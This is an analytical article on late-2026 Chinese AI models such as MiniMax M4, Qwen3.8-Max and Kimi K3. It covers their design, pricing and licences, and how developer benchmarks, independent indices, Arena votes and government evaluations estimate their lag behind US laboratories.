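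The model still has to store the keys and values of the other blocks, because a later token may need them. M4 moves most of them from the fast memory on the AI chip to solid-state drives, which are slower but have much more room. Fetching a block from a drive would normally delay the calculation, so M4 predicts which blocks a layer will need and loads them while the preceding layer is still running. MiniMax says this hides the delay completely, and that the stored keys and values take up a quarter as much space per token as in its previous design.

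After the main training run, MiniMax used a fifth as much computation for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Like DeepSeek with V4, it trained specialist models and merged them; MiniMax's covered 28 fields. Any improvement over M3 could come from this training, the new attention design or the model's size, and MiniMax didn't separate their effects in its launch post.

### M4's first results and terms

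Caixin counted 30 scores in MiniMax's own results and found M4 ahead of every other Chinese open model on 27 of them. M4 still trailed the best foreign closed models. As of 5 December, two days after M4's release, no independent benchmark scores seem to have been published.

The technology site ifanr had early access to M4 and published the first outside test, *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). In the headline, ifanr called M4 the "new king" and asked who said that Chinese models had fallen behind. The reviewers had M4 build 3D scenes in a browser, write an investment report and edit photographs by operating Adobe's Lightroom on screen. M4 worked out how to apply a setting to many photographs at once and finished editing them in 16 minutes. Two weeks earlier, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash had taken 40 minutes to edit the same number of photographs one by one.

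The reviewers judged M4 the best Chinese model they had used for office and research work, and level with GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at building web pages. They also found it modelled human faces poorly and was somewhat weaker overall than Google's Gemini 4. These are one outlet's impressions of tasks it chose itself, so they are weak evidence of M4's general level. But the reviewers were enthusiastic and still put M4 behind a US model, which is consistent with MiniMax's own figures.

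M4 is cheap for its size. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) lists M4 at $0.80 per million input tokens, $0.05 for cached input and $3.10 for output. The input for the 64-step agent task from the earlier price comparison would cost about $0.30, compared with $1.26 on Qwen3.8-Max at its August prices. The cost of a finished task will depend on how many tokens M4 needs, which nobody outside the company has measured.

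MiniMax says it will release the weights after its own staff and third parties complete safety evaluations, which it hopes will be done within weeks. TrustList's software directory entry, *MiniMax M4* (2026), adds that the company had not published a licence or release date. The entry also says that MiniMax reduced some of M4's cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer a separate edition to approved security researchers.

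Z.ai had held back GLM-5.3's weights in August for safety testing, and TechNode reported on 4 December that DeepSeek had set safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable model. Three of the five companies have now tied a release to safety in some way. If they continue, the wait between API access and open weights will probably grow beyond the days or weeks that were normal in the summer.

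### H3, the model MiniMax opened in August

While the large language model was in development, MiniMax released the weights of its video model, H3, on 3 August. The company had promised them within days in its 31 July announcement. The main part of H3 is a transformer with 33 billion parameters, the same general kind of network as a language model. According to the model card, H3 interprets prompts using Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

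The complete system works in three stages, which 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一* (2026) describes:

1. H3-Context-IR works out how the user's text, images, video and sound relate to one another, and expands them into detailed instructions.
2. H3-Base generates a video with stereo sound. The shorter side of the picture is 768 pixels.
3. H3-Regenerate-2K generates the video again at 2K resolution, working from both the first version and the original material. This can restore small lettering and fine textures that the first version is too coarse to contain.

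MiniMax released only H3-Base. The first and third stages run on MiniMax's own computers, and customers pay to use them through the API. Developers can partly replace the first stage by following MiniMax's published prompt-writing guides. The third stage, which produces 2K output, is harder to replace. Hugging Face user AlperKTS asked for it in *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?* and was told that MiniMax would open it "once this set of technologies becomes stable". Four months later, the company does not appear to have done so.

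Alibaba similarly left image input out of Qwen3.8-Max's download, and the same caution about scores applies to H3. H3 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for editing video with sound on release day. The weights had only just come out, so the votes must have been for the hosted system and don't show how good H3-Base is by itself.

H3-Base is small enough to run at home. Willison ran a compressed version on a MacBook Pro after downloading about 115 gigabytes of files, and one clip took just under 45 minutes to generate. The picture was impressive, but the sound was speech-like nonsense, which Willison attributed to a prompt that gave no instructions for the audio.

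### A licence that excludes the US and the EU

MiniMax's licence for H3 does not cover the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea or the United States. People there need separate permission to run the downloaded model, though they can use the API. A user, Shinku, quoted the licence's definition of these "Excluded Territories" in *People in the United States of America can't use this model*. The first question in MiniMax's *Q&A About License* mistakenly asks why the licence is "limited to" these places, when it excludes them.

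MiniMax attributes the US restriction to its copyright dispute with Hollywood studios. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued the company for training on their films without permission and letting users generate their characters. Park reported in *中 미니맥스, 최신 영상 AI 모델 'H3' 韓·美·EU 사용 제한* (2026) that a US court refused in May to dismiss the case. MiniMax's explanation is convincing because the studios are already suing it, and it could no longer filter what the video model generates once Americans had their own copies.

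MiniMax is vaguer about why it excluded the other three markets. It cites unsettled rules on likenesses, copyright and content safety, but the only law it names is the EU's AI Act. MiniMax describes the exclusion as "not yet" rather than "not ever". In November, it released an image model, H3-Image, still with the same four exclusions, according to EconoTimes' *MiniMax H3-Image License Restricts Use Across Four Markets* (2026).

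The exclusion may be weaker in practice than it sounds. Officially, MiniMax reviews each application from an excluded market and checks that the applicant has safeguards. But someone who appears to be Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, told a user in the discussion below the Q&A that applicants get access automatically. Another user pointed out that nothing stops people from downloading the files anyway, so only companies worried about the legal risk are likely to comply.

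According to Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, the licence also requires products to display the name "MiniMax H3", and companies with yearly revenue above $20 million need written permission. H3 is even further from open source than K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, whose licences don't exclude whole countries.

It is still unclear what M4's licence will allow. The studios' lawsuit is about generated video, and MiniMax says video models face more complicated rules than text or code models. That is a reason to expect M4's weights to be available in the US and Europe. But MiniMax put strict commercial terms on an earlier language model, M2.7.

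### How much a reported plan is worth

MiniMax's largest language model grew more than sixfold in the 185 days between the launches of M3 and M4. Developing M4 may have taken longer than that, since MiniMax could have started before M3 came out. The project was already under way on 8 July, 148 days before M4's launch, so it took at least that long.

The July report gave the model's size to within 2% but was much less useful about timing. "As early as the third quarter" gave only the earliest possible date, so MiniMax broke no promise, but anyone who expected the model by the end of September was off by at least nine weeks. Size is easier to predict because a developer has to fix it before the main training run, whereas the launch date depends on how training and testing go.

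MiniMax has been more punctual over short periods. It released H3's weights three days after announcing the model and M3.1 Flash's weights after four. This makes its estimate of "weeks" for M4 fairly credible, although outside safety evaluations could cause delays that the earlier releases did not face. MiniMax has not yet opened H3's 2K stage, which it promised to do without giving a date.

A success like this can make plans look more reliable than they are, because journalists seldom follow up on models that companies quietly abandon. Listed companies also have a motive to talk about large models. Liu reported in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (2026) that MiniMax's shares rose by more than 19% on 3 December, before the evening launch.

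A planned model should not count when measuring the gap with US laboratories until outsiders can use it. US companies have unreleased models too, so comparing China's plans with America's products would make the gap look smaller than it is. Competitors also release newer models while a plan is being carried out. In July the leading competitors were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but by the time M4 arrived, reviewers were comparing it with GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4.

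MiniMax's pace can't be taken as typical of Chinese companies. Moonshot took a year to go from K2, with about a trillion parameters, to K3, with 2.8 trillion. MiniMax started from a much smaller model, and by the time it finished, two competitors had published the designs of models about as large. Its pace also can't be compared with that of Anthropic or OpenAI, which could have made a similar jump in the same six months without publishing either model's size.

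## Test scores from developers, independent testers and blind votes

MiniMax published its own scores for M4, and nobody else has checked them yet, which is normal in the first days after a launch. Independent testers usually publish results within a few weeks, and public votes keep arriving for months. The summer's models now have independent results and public votes, which readers can compare with the developers' figures.

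### Alibaba's own table

Qwen tested Qwen3.8-Max on 31 benchmarks and published the results beside those of its predecessor and three US models. The table shows seven of those benchmarks.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 74.5 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| PaperBench | 64.8 | 93.0 | 80.3 | 88.8 | 90.5 |
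| DeepSWE 1.1 | 21.6 | 56.6 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 60.6 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.6 |
| JobBench | 31.3 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 57.4 | 45.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4 | 43.6 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 47.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.4 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 94.1 |

The first four rows are coding-agent tests. JobBench covers professional work, and the last two rows are exam questions.

Qwen3.8-Max beat Qwen3.7-Max on all 31 tests. Excluding two tests that give Elo ratings, its gains average 19 points on coding-agent tests, 12 on other agent tests and 6 on tests of general ability. Wallstreetcn also noticed the larger gains on agent work. They match how Alibaba trained the model, which included reinforcement learning on tasks several days long, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

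Scores on GPQA Diamond are too close to the ceiling to show whether Qwen3.8-Max improved. All five models scored between 92 and 94, and its 0.2-point gain is less than half a question on a 198-question test. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam still have plenty of room to rise, but Qwen3.8-Max gained only 2.2 points and trailed Fable 5 by almost 10. This is better evidence that its academic knowledge and reasoning had barely improved.

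Across the whole table, Qwen3.8-Max beat Opus 4.8 on 20 tests and lost on 10. It beat Fable 5 on 7 of the 26 tests for which both have scores and lost on 17. Fable 5's biggest leads were in software engineering, with 12 points on SWE-bench Pro, 13 on DeepSWE and 15 on FrontierSWE. Qwen3.8-Max beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 13 tests and lost on 14.

That last result probably overstates Qwen's strength against Sol, because of the harnesses used. Sol ran in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, on Terminal Bench and SkillsBench, and had the highest score of the five models on both. For four other coding tests, Qwen's notes name only Claude Code, the harness of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Sol came fourth on all four, ahead of only the older Qwen3.7-Max. The tests differ in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the harness lowered Sol's scores. But Qwen3.8-Max beat Sol on those four tests, and without them its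 record against Sol is 9 wins and 14 losses.

Some of Alibaba's testing choices were fair to its rivals. For Terminal Bench, it used the best published score it could find for each rival, whatever the harness, but ran its own model only in Claude Code. For SWE-bench Pro, it corrected faulty tasks and re-ran every model on the corrected version. The comparison within its table is therefore fair, but its score of 67.7 isn't comparable with SWE-bench Pro scores in other companies' tables.

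Some scores also mean less than the test's name suggests. Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0 on PaperBench, but Qwen ran the test in "Code-Dev" mode, which grades the code a model writes to replicate a research paper without checking whether running it reproduces the paper's results. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the code.

A developer also chooses which tests and rivals to include. Five of the 31 tests are Alibaba's own, and outsiders can't repeat them. The choice of rivals matters more here, because the table leaves out Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Claude Opus 5 was already out and leading the main independent ranking when Alibaba opened its API on 3 August. Kimi K3 is the model most buyers would have compared with Qwen3.8-Max.

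### The 16-day coding project

Alibaba's most widely reported result came from a software project, not a test. According to *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布* (于, 2026), Qwen3.8-Max worked on the project, oh-my-cli, for 16 days without human help and made 265 commits (saved changes to the code) on GitHub.

This shows that the model, in the right harness, can keep working for more than two weeks without getting stuck, whereas earlier models often lost track of a task within hours. Alibaba did not report most of what a buyer would want to know, including how many such runs it started, how good the finished software is, and how another model would have done with the same instructions. The agent made about one commit every 87 minutes, but that measures only activity, since making a mistake and then undoing it counts as two commits.

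Alibaba's other showcase results have similar gaps. In about 500 steps the model cut a chip design from 8,298 logic gates to 678, but how impressive that is depends on how wasteful the starting design was. It beat 458 human teams in a data-science contest within 24 hours, but the contest was part of a 2025 conference, so winning methods may have been online when Alibaba trained the model. In a 125-hour research run it reproduced a paper on AI reasoning and then raised the score on a 30-question 2024 mathematics contest by another 2.7 points, which is less than one question is worth.

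Of these, a simulated online shop that each model runs for 365 days comes closest to a measurement, because other models did the same task. Qwen3.8-Max came first, finishing with 4.16 times its starting money, though Alibaba could be expected to do well at running an online shop.

### Moonshot's table for K3

Moonshot AI said K3 consistently beat every model it tested except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its admission that K3 trails those two is more credible than most claims in a launch post, because a company has no reason to invent a weakness in its own product.

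The notes to Moonshot's table show the same difficulties as Alibaba's. Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, on most of the coding tests, while many rivals' scores came from leaderboards or other companies' announcements. The official leaderboard for one of these tests, DeepSWE, provides a useful check because it runs models in a simple shared harness, mini-SWE-agent. K3 scored 67.3 there, just below the 70.0 and 73.0 that Alibaba lists for Fable 5 and Sol. Alibaba reported only 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, even after taking the better result from two harnesses.

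Moonshot ran PostTrainBench on NVIDIA's H20 chips instead of the official H100s. It also ran SWE Marathon on H20s and adjusted that test's speed requirements to suit them. Both changes are reasonable for a company that has H20s, but the results can't be compared with the official ones.

Anthropic's safeguards pass some requests meant for Fable 5 to a fallback model, so Fable 5's scores partly reflect that model's performance. Moonshot counted fallbacks on 35% of SWE Marathon's tasks and warned that they may have lowered Fable 5's result. Alibaba gives a similar warning in its notes, but no figure. Developers' tables may therefore understate Fable 5's capability while showing fairly accurately what customers get.

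### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

An independent tester avoids some of these problems by running every model itself under the same conditions. The best-known composite score is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The firm scores each test from 0 to 100%, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The summer weights come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the version 5.0.1 weights come from the firm's current methodology.

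| Test | What it covers | Weight, June (4.1) | Weight, autumn (5.0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Office work | 20% | – |
| Terminal-Bench | Work in a terminal | 16% | 10% |
| τ³-Bench Banking | Bank customers' requests | 14% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 12% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Facts, and admitting ignorance | 12% | 15% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 8% | – |
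| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 6% | – |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 6% | – |
| CritPt | Physics research problems | 6% | 10% |
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects lasting weeks | – | 15% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | – | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work in a terminal | – | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks across business apps | – | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Long professional documents | – | 5% |

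Only four of the nine summer tests survived, and the newer index uses later or harder versions of them.

Most tests count only first attempts, and the firm repeats many of them three or five times to reduce the effect of luck. Office work has no answer key, so other models judge it. In AA-Briefcase, judges check each piece of work against a list of requirements and pick the better of two submissions. The firm combines the results into an Elo rating, subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 50%, which at a weight of 15% adds 7.5 points to the index.

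The weights reflect the firm's opinion of what matters, and different weights would produce a different ranking. The tests are mainly in English, which may put Chinese models at a disadvantage. All of AA-Briefcase's judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The firm uses a panel to limit how much any judge can favour its own developer's models. Chinese models can't benefit from any favouritism that remains, but the effect is probably small.

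### Why K3 went from 57 to 60

K3 scored 57 at launch, and Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it three points behind Fable 5 and two behind GPT-5.6 Sol. CTech's *China's AI competition intensifies as Alibaba unveils its biggest model* still reported a score of 57 in early August. By mid-August its score was 60, although the model had not changed.

The grading changed on 6 August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.1.1, which replaced the models that grade three of the tests and corrected errors in the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points. K3's rise from 57 to 60 could be as little as 2 points before rounding, so the update could account for all of it, but K3 must have gained more than most models. The firm did not publish a separate explanation for K3.

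The table keeps the versions apart. Only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | 4.1 (July) | 4.1.1 (from 6 August) | 4.3 (September) | 5 (autumn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 63 | 51 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 | 50 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | – | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 60 | 42 to 47 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 60 | 42 to 47 | – |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56 | 58 | 40 | 34 |
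| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 57 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 52 | 38 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 52 | – | 20 |

(Qwen3.8-Max's 56 dates from its launch in early August, just before the update. Its 40 is for the downloadable version, and its 34 for the paid service as updated on 2 September.)

Comparing scores from different versions of the index is misleading. K3 was ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on both versions, but comparing K3's 57 from July with Qwen3.8-Max's 58 from August would put Qwen ahead. Raschka, who republishes the index alongside notes on each model's design, stores the date of every set of scores for this reason.

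In the August figures, the best Chinese models scored three points below the best US model. GLM-5.3 matched K3's score with about a quarter of the parameters. In a post carried by Techmeme, the firm put GLM-5.3 7 points above GLM-5.2, a gain that came from new post-training alone. Qwen3.8-Max scored one point above Opus 4.8, close to what Alibaba's own table implies. Despite its gaps, the table therefore gave a roughly accurate idea of the model's level.

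### What harder tests did to the gap

In September, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests because the best models had nearly mastered them. It dropped GPQA Diamond and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40%, so that developers could not train their models on that material (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later, it raised the share to 45% in version 4.3 and added a harder Terminal-Bench.

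Every model's score fell, but Qwen3.8-Max's fell further than the leaders'. Its gap behind Fable 5 grew from 4 points in August to 10. According to Artificial Analysis, K3 and GLM-5.3 still led the open models, and the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash was third with 42. The table gives a range for K3 and GLM-5.3 because neither is among the models the firm lists at 47 or above.

Points on different versions are not equivalent, so the gap did not literally more than double. But Qwen's drop still needs an explanation, and several are possible.

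The firm later reduced the weight of the tests Qwen3.8-Max was best at. In August, Qwen3.8-Max had the highest banking score of any model, 51.3%, and that test made up 14% of the index. The firm had cut the test's weight to 5% by the time it removed the test in version 4.3. It also cut the weight of GDPval-AA, where Qwen3.8-Max was near the top, from 20% to 10%.

The September score is also for the downloadable model, which doesn't accept images. GDP.pdf gives page images to models that accept them and extracted text to text-only models. This can't account for much of the drop, because GDP.pdf had a weight of 10% and the best model scored only 33% on it, so even a zero would have put Qwen only about three points behind that model in the overall score.

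Another possibility is that Chinese developers had trained their models on questions like those in the public tests, so the models did worse on private questions. GLM-5.3's score on AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private, gives little support for this. It scored 62.2%, against 68.5% for OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra and 66.7% for Grok 4.6. However, developers can practise on a public set of similar tasks, so the result does not rule out training aimed at the benchmark.

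The simplest explanation is that easier tests had hidden real differences. Qwen3.8-27B's scores fit this. In August, Willison called the model "truly astonishing" because it scored 52, level with GPT-5.6 Luna and only 6 points below Qwen3.8-Max, which is almost 90 times as large. On the current index it scores 20, which is 14 points below Qwen3.8-Max, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*. It is still remarkable for its size, but Qwen3.8-Max is much better at long and difficult work.

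### Blind votes on Arena

On Arena.AI, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two models without their names, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On 3 August, Qwen3.8-Max had a rating of 1,668 for building web interfaces, 37 points behind the strongest version of Claude Opus 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026). On this rating scale, a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. A 37-point lead means voters would prefer Claude's page in 55% of comparisons.

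The other leads over Qwen3.8-Max, as given in *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, were smaller still.

| Ranking | Model ahead | Lead in points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web interfaces, 3 August | Claude Opus 5 | 37 | 55% |
| Web interfaces, later report | Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 53% |
| Web interfaces, later report | Kimi K3 | 8 | 51% |
| Images | Claude Fable 5 | 14 | 52% |

Opus 5 led by 37 points in one report and 19 in the other. The reports may refer to different settings of Opus 5, since the later one puts Qwen fourth but names only two of the three models above it. The ratings may also have changed between reports, because Arena recalculates them as votes come in and a new model starts with few votes. Each model's rating also depends on its opponents' ratings, so it can change when they win or lose against other models.

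Separating two closely rated models can take thousands of votes. Near an even match, one Elo point changes the expected share of wins by about 0.14 percentage points. After 1,000 direct votes, chance can move the observed share by 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 Elo points. Confirming that K3's 8-point lead was real would take roughly 7,000 votes between the two models. Arena needs fewer direct votes because each model's matchups with other models also count, but models a few points apart often swap places even when neither has changed.

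GDPval-AA, which calculates scores the same way but uses models as judges, is another example. At launch, The Decoder reported that only Opus 5 scored higher than Qwen3.8-Max, which had 1,739. A later list also put Fable 5 ahead, with 1,743. That four-point lead implies that Fable 5 would win 50.6% of head-to-head comparisons with Qwen3.8-Max.

Blind votes measure whether people like a result, which fixed tests don't. They are less reliable when people can't easily judge the result. Visitors can see that one web page looks better than another, but few will check whether a long legal analysis is correct or run a program for an hour to find its bugs. Voters may also reward a pleasant tone or neat formatting. Votes probably understate the differences between strong models, both because of these limits and because many requests are easy enough for all of them to handle well.

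### Where the scores agree

The summer's Chinese models were close behind Anthropic's best in all three kinds of evidence, but none came first overall in any of them. The order of the Chinese models varied by measure. K3 was ahead of Qwen3.8-Max on the Intelligence Index and DeepSWE, and marginally ahead in Arena's votes on web interfaces. Qwen3.8-Max was the highest-ranked Chinese model in Arena's text ranking, and it led K3 by 54 points on GDPval-AA, which implies winning 58% of comparisons.

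Estimates of the gap with the US models also vary. It looked trivial in Arena's votes, small in the August index and substantial in September's harder tests. The harder tests deserve the most weight in judging which laboratory has the more capable model, because the top scores are still below the maximum and developers have seen less of the content. Arena's votes are a better guide for choosing a model to build a web page.

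### The standing in December

By December, American and Chinese developers both had newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Intelligence Index, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, where Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it when it was released in November. China's strongest models include Moonshot's K3.1, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max and MiniMax's M4, but M4 has no independent scores yet.

Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November. It again has 2.4 trillion parameters, but uses 71 billion of them for each token instead of 95 billion. In Alibaba's own table it scored best on 4 of 16 tests, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or K3.1 led the other 12. Since developers pick the tests for their own launches, this is close to an admission that Qwen4-Max is not the best model overall. GPT-6 Astra was also already out of date,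 because OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra that month.

The cleanest comparison on the current index uses slightly older models. Artificial Analysis gives the September version of Qwen3.8-Max a score of 34. GPT-6 Astra, released at about the same time, scores 57, according to the firm's *GPT-6 Astra*. The firm puts the median for comparable models at 44. The 23-point gap is far larger than the August scores suggested, but it overstates how far Chinese models trail the leaders, because K3 and GLM-5.3 were both ahead of Qwen3.8 in September.

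Among open models, which anyone can download, however, the five highest scorers on the September index were all Chinese: GLM-5.3, K3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL became the leading US open model in mid-October with a score of 26. Qwen3.8-Max scored above 26 on both versions of the index used that autumn.

Alibaba's new flagship does not add to that lead. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that the company kept the model's weights closed, three months after opening a Max model for the first time. Alibaba has promised to release smaller Qwen4 models. Its best model and its best open model are therefore different again, so a comparison with US laboratories has to specify which one it uses.

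## Estimates of the gap in months

A gap of 23 index points is hard to interpret, so analysts often restate it in months. They usually take a Chinese model's score, find the first US model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. The result depends heavily on which scores and dates they use, and reasonable choices put K3 anywhere from five weeks to seven months behind.

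### K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on the August index

Version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index is useful for a worked example because it covers both Chinese models and their closest US rivals. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports scores of 60 for K3, 58 for Qwen3.8-Max and 57 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 scored 62. The blogger scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3 and Fable 5 37 days before, which puts their releases on 28 May and 9 June.

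| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 58 |
| Launch | 16 July | 3 August |
| Time since Fable 5, the first US model to reach that score | 37 days | 55 days |
| Time since Opus 4.8, the closest US model below it | 49 days | 67 days |
| Lag | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 1.8 to 2.2 months |

The method gives the lower figure in each range when applied strictly. The higher figure allows for the likelihood that a US model with exactly K3's score would have appeared between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Qwen3.8-Max's lag is longer only because it came out 18 days later. Its lower score makes no difference, since no US model scored between 58 and 60.

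By its other release dates, Qwen3.8-Max was 1.3 months behind Fable 5 at its preview and 2.1 months behind when Alibaba published the weights.

### The same method on a broader measure

scaling01 regards the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, because agent work and short coding problems make up 58% of it and the firm sets the weights by hand. The essay prefers a measure from the research organisation Epoch AI, described in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). The ECI combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from exam research. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

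1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise from there. Epoch fits capability, difficulty and slope together to the scores it has collected. Models therefore don't all need to take the same tests, and an easy test has little influence on the ranking of strong models.

From the results available in July, scaling01 calculated an unofficial ECI score of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In a table that Epoch AI published before K3 came out, the first US model to reach 155.5 is GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February. By this estimate, K3 is 5.3 months behind, more than four times its lag on the Intelligence Index. The lag would be 7.1 months at the bottom of the interval, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, and 2.8 months at the top, which matches GPT-5.5 from April.

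scaling01's own range is 4.4 to 5.3 months. The essay uses slightly different US scores, which place K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex.

The two measures disagree so much partly because K3 did unusually well on the tests in the Intelligence Index. scaling01 converted K3's index score into an ECI score, using the usual relationship between the two, and got 158.3, which would have put K3 only 2.8 months behind. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

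The essay was written before Qwen3.8-Max came out. If Qwen3.8-Max were as capable as K3, its lag on the ECI would be 5.9 months, longer than K3's because it launched later. If anything, its lag may be slightly longer still, since it scored lower than K3 on the Intelligence Index.

Lags can also change abruptly because the best US score rises in jumps. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April with an ECI score of 149.9, a level GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 followed 13 days later with 151.6. The first US model to score above that was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. The 1.7-point difference between the two Chinese models shortened the lag from eight months to five.

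Those lags are all measured back from a Chinese model to the US model it matches. The result is different when the lag is measured forward, from a US model's release until a Chinese model matches it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no Chinese model in Epoch's table passed it until 20 April 2026, 8.4 months later. K2.6, one of the two models that passed it that day, has a backward lag of five months. Most published estimates use the backward lag because nobody knows the forward one until the Chinese model comes out.

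### What the main testers found

Epoch AI has published two estimates based on the ECI. One compares Chinese and US models from 2023 to December 2025. The other, Edwards and Emberson's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), compares open and closed models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tested V4-Pro (CAISI, 2026) and then GLM-5.2 (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute tested the same two models' hacking abilities (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The nonprofit METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

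| Tester | Chinese models covered | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to December 2025 | Many benchmarks, combined | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Leading open models since January 2026 | Many benchmarks, combined | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | 9 benchmarks in 5 fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks in 4 fields | About 6 months; about 4 for cyber |
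| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro (preview) | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Kimi K3 | Cyber | No figure in months |
| METR, May | Up to Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | Mostly software | No figure in months |

None of these estimates covers Qwen3.8-Max, and the only one that covers K3 does not give the gap in months. Applying the estimates in months to the summer's largest models means extrapolating from smaller and older models.

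Edwards and Emberson's four-month estimate accompanies a gap of 8 ECI points, for which Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because Epoch AI says the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch uses to illustrate the size of the gap, were released eight and a half months apart. A possible reason for the mismatch is that the gap in points grows whenever a US company launches a better model, while a lag measured backward from the open model's release stays fixed. If so, both figures describe the same result, but four months makes the gap look smaller.

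CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form with the same slope for every task. On its scale, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of 28 points. As on Arena's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4-Pro has an even chance. CAISI gives margins for these scores but not for its estimate of eight months.

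In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro had performed level with models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report, such as CAISI's private PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. V4-Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5.

On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated multi-step attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute gives the second result less weight because it has fewer such simulations, and it thinks its set-up slightly understates what open models can do. CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber ability to Opus 4.6, so the four-month cyber lag is the best corroborated figure in the table.

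When the two institutes tested K3 together, they found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best US models. In one 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, K3 step 17, and the leading US models step 28 or 29. K3's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. UK AISI planned to give K3 the same tests as GLM-5.2 once its weights were public, but it does not appear to have published a lag for K3 since.

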